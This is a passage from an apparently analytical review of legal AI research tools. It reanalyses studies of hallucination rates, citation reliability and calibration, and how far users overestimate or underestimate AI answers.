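The paper's "strict" rates also seem inconsistent with its ordinary rates. They count only claims that contradict the evidence, which are a subset of unsupported claims, so they should be lower. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contained a contradicted claim and only 8.3% contained an unsupported one. The most likely explanation is that the software compared claims with only the reference answer for the strict rate, so a claim could contradict that answer and still match a retrieved passage. If so, the paper's headline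 figure of "less than 10%" for the best systems leaves out some wrong answers.

### Checking one claim per answer

GPT-5 with BM25 shows best how the choice of unit could mislead a user. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, and an average answer contained 17.9 claims. If errors were independent of one another, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.985^{17.9} \approx 0.24$$

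The study found unsupported claims in 30 of 149 answers (20.1%), even though the system was right about 98.5% of its individual claims.

The observed share is lower than the prediction because errors cluster. The 30 faulty answers contained 51 unsupported claims, and 15 of those answers accounted for 36 of them. Errors were also more common in long answers. The 1.5% is an average of each answer's error rate, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Pooling all the claims gives about 1.9%, from which the formula predicts a share of 29%, so the clustering is stronger than it appeared in the first comparison.

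Suppose a careful user checks one randomly chosen claim from each answer against the law. Each check has a 1.5% chance of finding a problem, so after 20 answers there is a 74% chance (0.985²⁰) that the user has found none, although about four of the answers probably contain an unsupported claim. A user who concluded that 98.5% of the *answers* were sound would overestimate the true figure, 79.9%, by almost 19 percentage points.

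In this example, a careful user's checks give a good estimate of how often a single claim is supported, but the user mistakenly applies that estimate to the whole answer. In a faulty answer, checking one claim at random finds an unsupported one only about 7% of the time (1.5 divided by 20.1). If one of an answer's 18 claims is unsupported, the user must check nine to have an even chance of finding it.

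Real users don't choose which claims to check at random. A lawyer who first checks the claim the advice depends on may catch the errors that matter with far fewer checks, but someone who checks whichever claim has the most convenient link could do worse than chance.

Claim-level error rates also depend on how finely an evaluator divides the text. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give the example of a summary stating that a life insurance policy was valued at $10 million. The witness had confirmed the amount but had not said that it was life insurance. The sentence is unsupported if it counts as one claim but half right if it counts as two, so splitting it lowers the system's error rate without any change to the text. Splitting does not change the share of answers with at least one error.

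### Harder questions and other users

To see whether their results held elsewhere, Das and colleagues had an outside legal expert write 142 more questions, half on each law, then tested six of the eight systems on them. The results only partly support their conclusion that the pattern was much the same. Llama, the weakest model, did badly again. But GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the civil code in the first test, gave an unsupported claim in 33.8% of its answers on that law, up from 8.3%. In the new test, GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest share of such answers on both laws (4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code). It looks much worse by the strict measure, with a contradicted claim in 18.3% of its GDPR answers, against 12.7% for GPT-5.

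The GDPR results for GPT-5 with BM25 also show that measuring error in only one unit can be misleading. On the expert's questions, 7.2% of its claims were unsupported, nearly five times the rate in the first test. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%, because the answers were about five claims long instead of 18.

Questions with a false premise were often difficult. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. The benchmark has only 13 of these questions, too few to say much, and GPT-5 with BM25 made no unsupported claims on any of them. The outside expert wrote many more, including 26 on the GDPR. All six systems did worse on those 26 than on general research questions. GPT-5 with BM25 made an unsupported claim in 30.8%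 of its answers to them, compared with 15.6% for general questions. On the civil code, false premises raised the rate for four of the six systems.

Das and colleagues also labelled each benchmark question as one likely to come from a citizen, a public official or a legal expert, though no citizens or officials took part. They report that expert questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, perhaps because experts phrase questions more precisely. On the civil code, the weaker models followed this pattern only when paired with BM25. Llama with BM25 made unsupported claims in 80% of its answers to citizens' questions and 26.2% of its answers to experts' questions. With E5, Llama did worse on experts' questions, with unsupported claims in 35.9% of answers, compared with 22.9% for citizens' questions.

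GPT-5 did worse on the experts' questions than on the citizens' with either retriever, and on both laws:

| Share of answers with an unsupported claim | Citizen | Official | Legal expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5, GDPR | 0% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-5, civil code | 2.9% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| E5 + GPT-5, GDPR | 5.0% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5, civil code | 5.7% | 6.9% | 31.1% |

The citizens' questions were mostly about plain facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. There were only 20 of them on the GDPR and 35 on the civil code, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test. But the direction is the same in all four rows, which suggests that lawyers could also overestimate a system's reliability by trying it out on a few simple questions and then using it for difficult ones.

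### When the right authority is missing

Ordinary accuracy tests can also make a model look better than it is by always including the right answer among the options. In CaseHOLD, a standard legal test, the model reads an excerpt from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, then chooses which of five holdings (court decisions on a point of law) belongs to the cited case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the test's 5,314 items with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these".

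The best of six general language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 88.2% on the original test but still chose a wrong holding 37.8% of the time when the correct one was missing. The worst, the older GPT-4o-mini, did so 85.6% of the time. All six were cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and none could search, so a full research assistant may well do better. But a research assistant's retriever often fails to find the decisive document, which leaves the assistant in a similar situation. Someone who knew only the 88.2% score would expect too much of the model in those cases.

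A more cautious model from the company TypeSafe, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the same items. It also chose "none of these" for 26.2% of the items that had a correct holding. Demir argues that wrongly choosing "none of these" is the less serious mistake, because it only makes a lawyer do an extra search, while a wrong holding may end up in a court filing.

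### Counting citations

Long reports pose a further problem because every citation in them can fail. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven systems on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. The systems included two commercial products, Farui and Deli, and Deli's deep-research system. The evaluation scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the point it is cited for. It multiplied the three scores, so a citation that failed completely on any one of them scored zero, and then averaged the results over each report.

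Farui had the highest trust score, 0.91 out of 1, but it covered only 40% of what the tasks required. A report with no citations received a perfect trust score, which probably helped any system that cited little. Alibaba's deep-research system, Qwen, supplied the most legal evidence and had the lowest trust score, 0.72. Across nine systems and configurations, excluding Farui, those that cited more sources strongly tended to have lower trust scores (a rank correlation of −0.92). With only nine data points, this correlation just describes the systems tested, but it makes sense because each added citation is another opportunity for error.

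Li and colleagues also changed one system step by step, starting from a Qwen model without search:

| Version | Legal evidence supplied (0 to 1) | Citation trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Search of statutes | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Search of statutes and cases | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| The same, revised after a check that sources exist | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| The same, revised after a check of all three points | 0.42 | 0.89 |

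Adding case search raised the number of cases cited from 4 to 146 over the 72 reports. The reports looked much better researched, but their citations were slightly less reliable on average. Revising the reports after a check that the sources exist fixed most of the invented cases, but the cases that remained scored a little worse on the other two points. So a user who clicks on a few links, finds real judgments and trusts the rest has tested only whether those cases exist, which is the easiest of the three points.

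### Legal warrant

A statement can match a genuine source and still be bad advice. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, September 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks an assistant whether they have 30 days to appeal. The assistant answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real, current and on the right subject, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

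They propose to judge legal answers by "warrant". A claim is warranted if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current, and has the legal force that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion does not warrant a statement about what the law is, even if the assistant quotes it accurately.

This is a stricter test than the one in the Luxembourg study, where a match with any retrieved passage was enough. The two tests could give very different results. Of the claims that GPT-4 with BM25 made about the GDPR, 54.3% matched the reference answer, about 43% matched only a retrieved passage, and 2.9% matched neither. Many of the claims that matched only a passage are no doubt harmless extra detail, but the software could not distinguish them from rules that did not apply to the question.

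Warrant also changes which claims count. Taranukhin and Shwartz would check only "consequential" claims, those that might change what the user does, and weight each by the harm an error could cause. With w for the weight of a claim, the error rate becomes

$$\frac{\text{sum of } w \text{ over the unwarranted claims}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ over all consequential claims}}$$

Suppose an answer makes 18 such claims and gets only the appeal deadline wrong. If all the claims count equally, the error rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. If the deadline has a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, the rate is 10 in 27, or 37%. These weights are invented, and others would give a different figure, which is a weakness of the proposal. But counting all errors equally is also a choice of weights, and few clients would choose it.

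So far, the evidence for warrant is only illustrative. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six questions by hand and showed that an answer could cite a real, relevant source and still fail on warrant, but they did not test any actual system. They estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and they expect experts to disagree where the law is unsettled.

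### Commercial products since the 2024 audit

The main independent test of American products since the Stanford audit is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It tested three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work, with reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it.

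The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covers the quality of sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points for being brief. The products lost points when they misread the context, as in a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%, while several of the products answered it as a real estate question.

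The graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and the 80% accuracy figure is the average share of those points. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* treats it as the share of correct answers when it concludes that "roughly one in five responses contains errors". The published average, equivalent to 2.4 points, could mean that 80% of the answers earned three points and the rest none. It could also mean that 40% earned three and 60% earned two, which the graders gave for an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor errors or omissions. A lawyer who thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being fully correct could therefore be right about these products or far too optimistic.

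Unlike the Stanford audit's scale, this one takes off points for leaving out something important, so the scores say a little about completeness.

These products may not be typical of the market. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. If companies withdraw mostly when they do badly, the published scores are too high for the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the tested companies is its customer.

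No independent audit of the current Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants seems to have appeared. In *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, Alexander (2026) of Thomson Reuters presents the company's own benchmark for CoCounsel as closer to real legal work than bar exam questions are. That may be so, but the company is still testing its own product. Lawyers also can't assume that newer models have solved the problem. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

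### Errors that survive into finished work

All these tests grade a system's output, but a client or a court sees the work a lawyer produces with it. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of that work in a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* and first released in 2025. In the trial, 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six realistic assignments with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses RAG), with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model without access to a legal database) or with no AI.

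Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six assignments. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and that the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The graders found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. The 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students without AI produced about as many hallucinations as those with Vincent AI.

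If the students' assignments were split evenly, each tool contributed to about 250 pieces of work, so 3 and 11 hallucinations are very low rates compared with those in the audits. But these are not the tools' error rates, because the students could correct or discard whatever a tool gave them, and the counts do not show how often they had to. The tasks were also not all research, since one was to draft a non-disclosure agreement.

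Better presentation combined with uncertain accuracy is still a concern. If a supervising lawyer takes clear, well-organised writing as a sign of careful research, these tools would raise the lawyer's opinion of the work more than its accuracy justifies, though the trial did not test this.

### Lawyers' estimates of a named tool

There seems to be no published study in which lawyers estimated the accuracy of a particular research tool and researchers then scored the same answers. In an earlier trial, described in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that law students correctly predicted which tasks GPT-4 would help with most. But students could rank the tasks perfectly by usefulness and still believe that twice as many of its answers were correct as really were.

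Lawyers have made estimates of this kind about their own cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and Loftus (2010) asked 481 American attorneys to name the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case heading for trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it, then compared the estimates with the outcomes. The attorneys were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Lawyers have less at stake when judging a machine than when judging their own case, so the findings may not apply directly to research tools. But they are a reason not to assume that senior lawyers would judge a research tool more accurately than junior ones.

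## Asking users how likely each answer is to be right

Steyvers and colleagues collected such estimates from members of the public, but nobody seems to have collected them from lawyers. In the study's two main experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers from a language model and gave the probability that each one was correct. The researchers scored the same answers, so the participants' estimates can be compared directly with the answers' accuracy. The models did not search documents or cite sources, so the results are only indirect evidence about research assistants.

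### How the experiments worked

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. The third, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered short trivia questions. The methods section shows that this model was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each model also wrote an explanation of its answer. The participants, native English speakers living in the United States, read the question and the explanation, then estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. For trivia questions, the researchers told them not to look anything up.

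The researchers also wanted to know how confident the models were. A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model gave letter k the probability $q_k$ and chose letter j, its confidence was

$$\frac{q_j}{q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D}$$

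For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". Participants never saw these probabilities.

### How far people overestimated the models

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

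| Model | Answers correct | ECE, people | ECE, model | AUC, people | AUC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.6), much like the clinicians who rated their own answers before searching. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

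Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people overestimated all three models. They do not state the average rating, which the overestimation gap requires, but their other figures put limits on the gap. ECE adds overestimates and underestimates together, while the gap subtracts one from the other. Let O be the total of the overestimates across the confidence bins and U the total of the underestimates. Then ECE is O + U, and the gap is O − U, or 2O − ECE. The paper also reports an "overconfidence error" (OE), which multiplies each bin's overestimate by the average confidence in that bin. Confidence can't exceed 1, so O is at least as large as OE, and therefore

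$$2 \times \text{OE} - \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; \text{ECE}$$

The published OE values imply a gap of 18 to 26 percentage points for GPT-3.5 (OE 0.220), 17 to 29 for PaLM 2 (0.229) and 0 to 17 for GPT-4o-mini (0.084). If ratings in the overestimated bins averaged about 90%, the gaps would be roughly 22, 22 and 2 points. So people clearly overestimated GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions, but may have been nearly right on average about GPT-4o-mini, which answered trivia.

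All three models are several generations old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Newer models answer more of these questions correctly, so the gap has probably changed. The low AUC may have changed less, because it depends on whether readers can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Newer models may also write better explanations for their wrong answers.

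### Confidence and truth are different yardsticks

The paper's "calibration gap", which compares people's confidence with the model's own, is easy to mistake for the overestimation gap. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study, it reported that people overestimate the accuracy of language models and then quoted Steyvers on the calibration gap.

The model was underconfident on the trivia questions. The researchers chose the questions so that its confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of about 50%, but 63% of its answers were correct. A participant whose ratings averaged 63% would have had no overestimation gap, even though those ratings were about 13 points above the model's confidence. If participants had learned to match that confidence exactly, they would have ended up underestimating the model's accuracy.

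The multiple-choice models were overconfident, so if people had matched the models' confidence, they would still have overestimated accuracy, but by less. The models' internal confidence is still useful because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's ratings did, though it is a poor substitute for checking whether the answers were correct.

### Longer explanations and more cautious wording

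In the second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations so that each began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and had one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version had a median of 34. The shortest version, about nine words, contained only the answer and how sure the model was.

People gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The evidence for this difference was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the ratings were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it did not. But the extra text did not help people find the errors, as the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version.

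In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern among people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer read and let well-written errors pass. If length has the same effect on users of research assistants, the problem could be serious, because the tests of legal tools suggest that longer answers are more likely to contain an error.

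The wording had a stronger effect than length. People gave the lowest ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence:

| Model | ECE, ordinary wording | ECE, matched wording | AUC, ordinary wording | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
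| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

These improvements come from a simulation. The researchers showed participants wording that was unrelated to the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so no participant used a model whose wording consistently reflected its confidence. The researchers also chose the confidence levels that counted as "sure" or "not sure" to get the best results on the same data, which makes the improvements look somewhat larger. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.20 and the AUC 0.65 across all the levels they tried, which is still better than with ordinary wording.

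Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. On a question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, but when told to write a short explanation of why it was not sure, it concluded that the answer was D. Another experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the models reword their original explanations, and the results were similar.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Matching the model's wording to its confidence made their ratings better informed but did not make their choices more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. A lawyer with access to a law library could look up the right answer, so accurate warnings may be more useful to lawyers than they were to these participants.

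### Showing uncertainty on the screen

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw that uncertainty displayed in one of three ways: a bar with a single figure for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words where it was highest.

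None of the displays made people more accurate:

| Display | Participants' answers correct | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Steps of the argument | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, though with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points. Shading individual words significantly increased agreement with the AI, although a warning should reduce it. In every group, people accepted a little over half of the wrong answers.

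Participants did have more confidence in the AI's correct answers than in its wrong ones, with averages of 4.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale when there was no display. Such ratings can't measure how far people overestimated the answers, but the difference suggests that people can judge answers fairly well when they are free to check them. Steyvers and colleagues did not allow checking for trivia questions.

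The displays may have failed because the figures were not informative enough. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and two of the displays relied on what the model reported about itself, which can be misleading. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were generally about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Some models gave a wrong answer a probability close to zero when a user had proposed it, but up to 60% when it was their own.

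Newer models do not always do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from 11 models. One task was to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. A display based on a reasoning model might therefore be more useful than the displays in the medical experiment, at least for questions of this kind.

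### Hard questions, easy questions

The size of an overestimation gap depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what is now called the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that guessed people's age at death. When a guess had to be within one year of the true age, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but 9.6% of their guesses were right. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and 92.0% were right.

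The simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only as far as people notice it. Suppose a user's average belief in an assistant, in per cent, is always 40 plus half its accuracy:

| Questions | Accuracy | Belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy | 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |

The user judges the assistant the same way each time, but one researcher would report overestimation, another perfect calibration and a third underestimation. Real users could narrow these differences by learning how accurate an assistant is on each kind of question. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) show that people adjust somewhat when they find out which answers were wrong. In ordinary use, though, they often never find out.

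Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had little confidence so that they could study calibration at every level of confidence. As a result, two of the three models were less accurate on the selected questions than on the full sets. The last column of the next table shows what would happen to the gap if people's average ratings stayed the same on the full sets.

| Model | Accuracy, questions chosen | Gap | Accuracy, full set | Gap if ratings stayed the same |
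|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | +18 to +26 | 63% | +10 to +18 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | +17 to +29 | 51% | +16 to +28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0 to +17 | 85% | −22 to −5 |

The choice of questions made almost no difference for PaLM 2, but it may account for about a third of the gap for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the result could reverse, with people underestimating a model that was right 85% of the time. Their ratings would probably have risen on the easier set, but only a little, because they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59).

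Questions chosen to make a model fail can produce a very large gap between users' confidence and their accuracy. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used difficult questions and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the questions were about details of films. Access to the AI lowered accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to say they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. The 67-point gap between confidence and accuracy among people with access to the AI is not an estimate of how far people overestimate AI in general, since almost any trust in this advice would have been too much. The experiments were meant to test whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer, and they are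 good evidence that many do not.

The full MMLU and trivia sets don't represent real use either, because users choose what to ask. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model did on one question and predicting how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, much as they would about a person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who corrects everyone's grammar, and whom you would expect to be good at constructing sentences too. Language models often don't follow these patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A lawyer could therefore judge a research tool's reliability correctly for benchmark questions but overestimate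 it for the questions they actually ask.

### An 80-point gap from mismatched groups

Even when everyone answers the same questions, belief and accuracy can be measured in different groups of people. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, gave four maths problems to 23 people from a German university campus and reported a "belief-performance gap" of up to 80.8 percentage points. The gap was largest on the hardest problem, which asked how many units of two products a company should make to earn the most profit. According to the paper, this gap is the difference between the 93.8% of ChatGPT users who believed its answer was correct and the 13.0% of all respondents who solved the problem.

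The second percentage includes people who did not use ChatGPT, so their mistakes lower it. It also measures the answers people submitted, which could differ from what ChatGPT told them. The paper does not report how accurate the ChatGPT users were.

The 13.0% is itself doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 11 of the 23 respondents (47.8%) solved the problem, and that many of the others chose to make 80 units of one product and 20 of the other, when the best plan was 100 and none. With 47.8%, the same subtraction gives a gap of 46 points, but that is for all respondents. By one of the paper's counts, 12 of them used ChatGPT, and anywhere from none to 11 of those 12 could have been right, so the gap for ChatGPT users could have been anywhere from 2 to 94 points.

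The belief figures have a similar problem. The paper states that 90.9% of those who used ChatGPT on the easiest problem could prove the answer was correct, but only one person used it on that problem. One person's answer could only produce 0% or 100%, so people who had not used ChatGPT must have answered the question too. The study may still be right that people trust AI too much on hard problems, but its largest number is not evidence of how much they overtrust it.

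### When people expect too little

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats underestimating and overestimating AI as equally possible. Some evidence of underestimation comes from what people do with correct answers. When participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues replaced a model's multiple-choice answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time on the same questions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), one group could question a language model before choosing between two answers. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, so they must have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes another test in which an AI working alone outscored the people using it,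 who sometimes overruled it when it was right.

Rejecting correct answers does not prove that people underestimate a model overall. Someone may believe that a model is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%, and reject 10% of its answers, including some that are correct. This person overestimates the model but also has trouble telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and the AUC figures suggest that many users have the same trouble.

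*Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux's study of how people form expectations of AI, gives stronger evidence of underestimation. It found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so they think a system is bad in general if it fails an easy task and good if it succeeds at a hard one. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a model may pass a business school exam and still miscount the letters in a word. A lawyer who saw Westlaw's tool get well-known legal rules wrong, as it did in the Stanford audit, might expect it to fail at everything harder. Another who saw a chatbot pass the bar exam might trust it with simple questions that it gets wrong.

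In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people could use an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. They used it less when they saw more errors but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, so people may still have thought less of the AI after a mistake on an easy diagram while finding it worth using.

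People may also overrate their own judgment relative to an AI's. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested this with an AI that scored how likely someone was to be lying. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34). People may be more willing to accept an AI's answer to a legal question, since accusing someone of lying is more personal. But experiments from 2015, cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar reluctance with forecasts. People who had watched an algorithm make predictions became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

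## Whether users learn from repeated errors

A user who overestimates an assistant at first may correct the mistake with experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments by controlling how often an assistant was right. Participants learned to rely less on a bad assistant, but only if they saw the correct answers.

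### One participant's session

Take a student in the first experiment. The student began by answering 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was about a canoe floating in a swimming pool with a rock inside. If someone moves the rock from the canoe into the pool, does the water level rise or fall? (It falls, because a sunken rock displaces only its own volume of water, while a rock in a boat displaces its weight.)

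The software then picked five questions to discuss. The student had felt sure about four of them, and had answered two of those correctly and two incorrectly. The student had felt very unsure about the fifth.

For each question, the student exchanged messages with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged a little over one. The student then answered the question again, gave a new confidence rating and explained their answer. They saw the correct answer before starting the next conversation.

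In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so twice and an "unhelpful" one never did. All three agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student, which made it right about half the time, whatever its record.

The main measure was how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on this last question. Some would have switched anyway, so Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of switching by chance as

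$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

where c is the participant's initial confidence. In the first experiment, confidence in the last answer averaged only 21%, so about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

### With and without the correct answers

The second experiment was identical except that students never saw the correct answers. The third randomized whether students saw them. Each student's last question in the third experiment was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students in this experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

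The table gives the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on the last question:

| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
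| 3: sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: sure and correct, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: sure and correct, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The 61% and 21% figures for reliance on an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row differ mainly because of the last question. The 61% comes from students who barely had an opinion on it, and switching to the assistant's answer did them no harm on average because the assistant was right about half the time. The 21% comes from students who would have had to give up a correct answer they were almost certain of.

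Students who did not see the correct answers relied on the unhelpful assistant as much as on the helpful one. In the third experiment they switched slightly more often for the unhelpful assistant, but the difference was not significant. With about 50 students per group, the true difference could range from 30 points in favour of the unhelpful assistant to 10 in favour of the helpful one. This allows for a little learning, but nothing close to the 46-point difference among students who saw the correct answers.

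Those students noticed some of the errors even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 81% of cases if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But after rejecting a false claim, they were no more suspicious of the assistant on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

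Feedback also made students rely more on the helpful assistant. After learning that it had been right four times out of four, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. This complicates the paper's conclusion that trust in language models "is lost rather than gained", and it shows a danger in learning from a good record.

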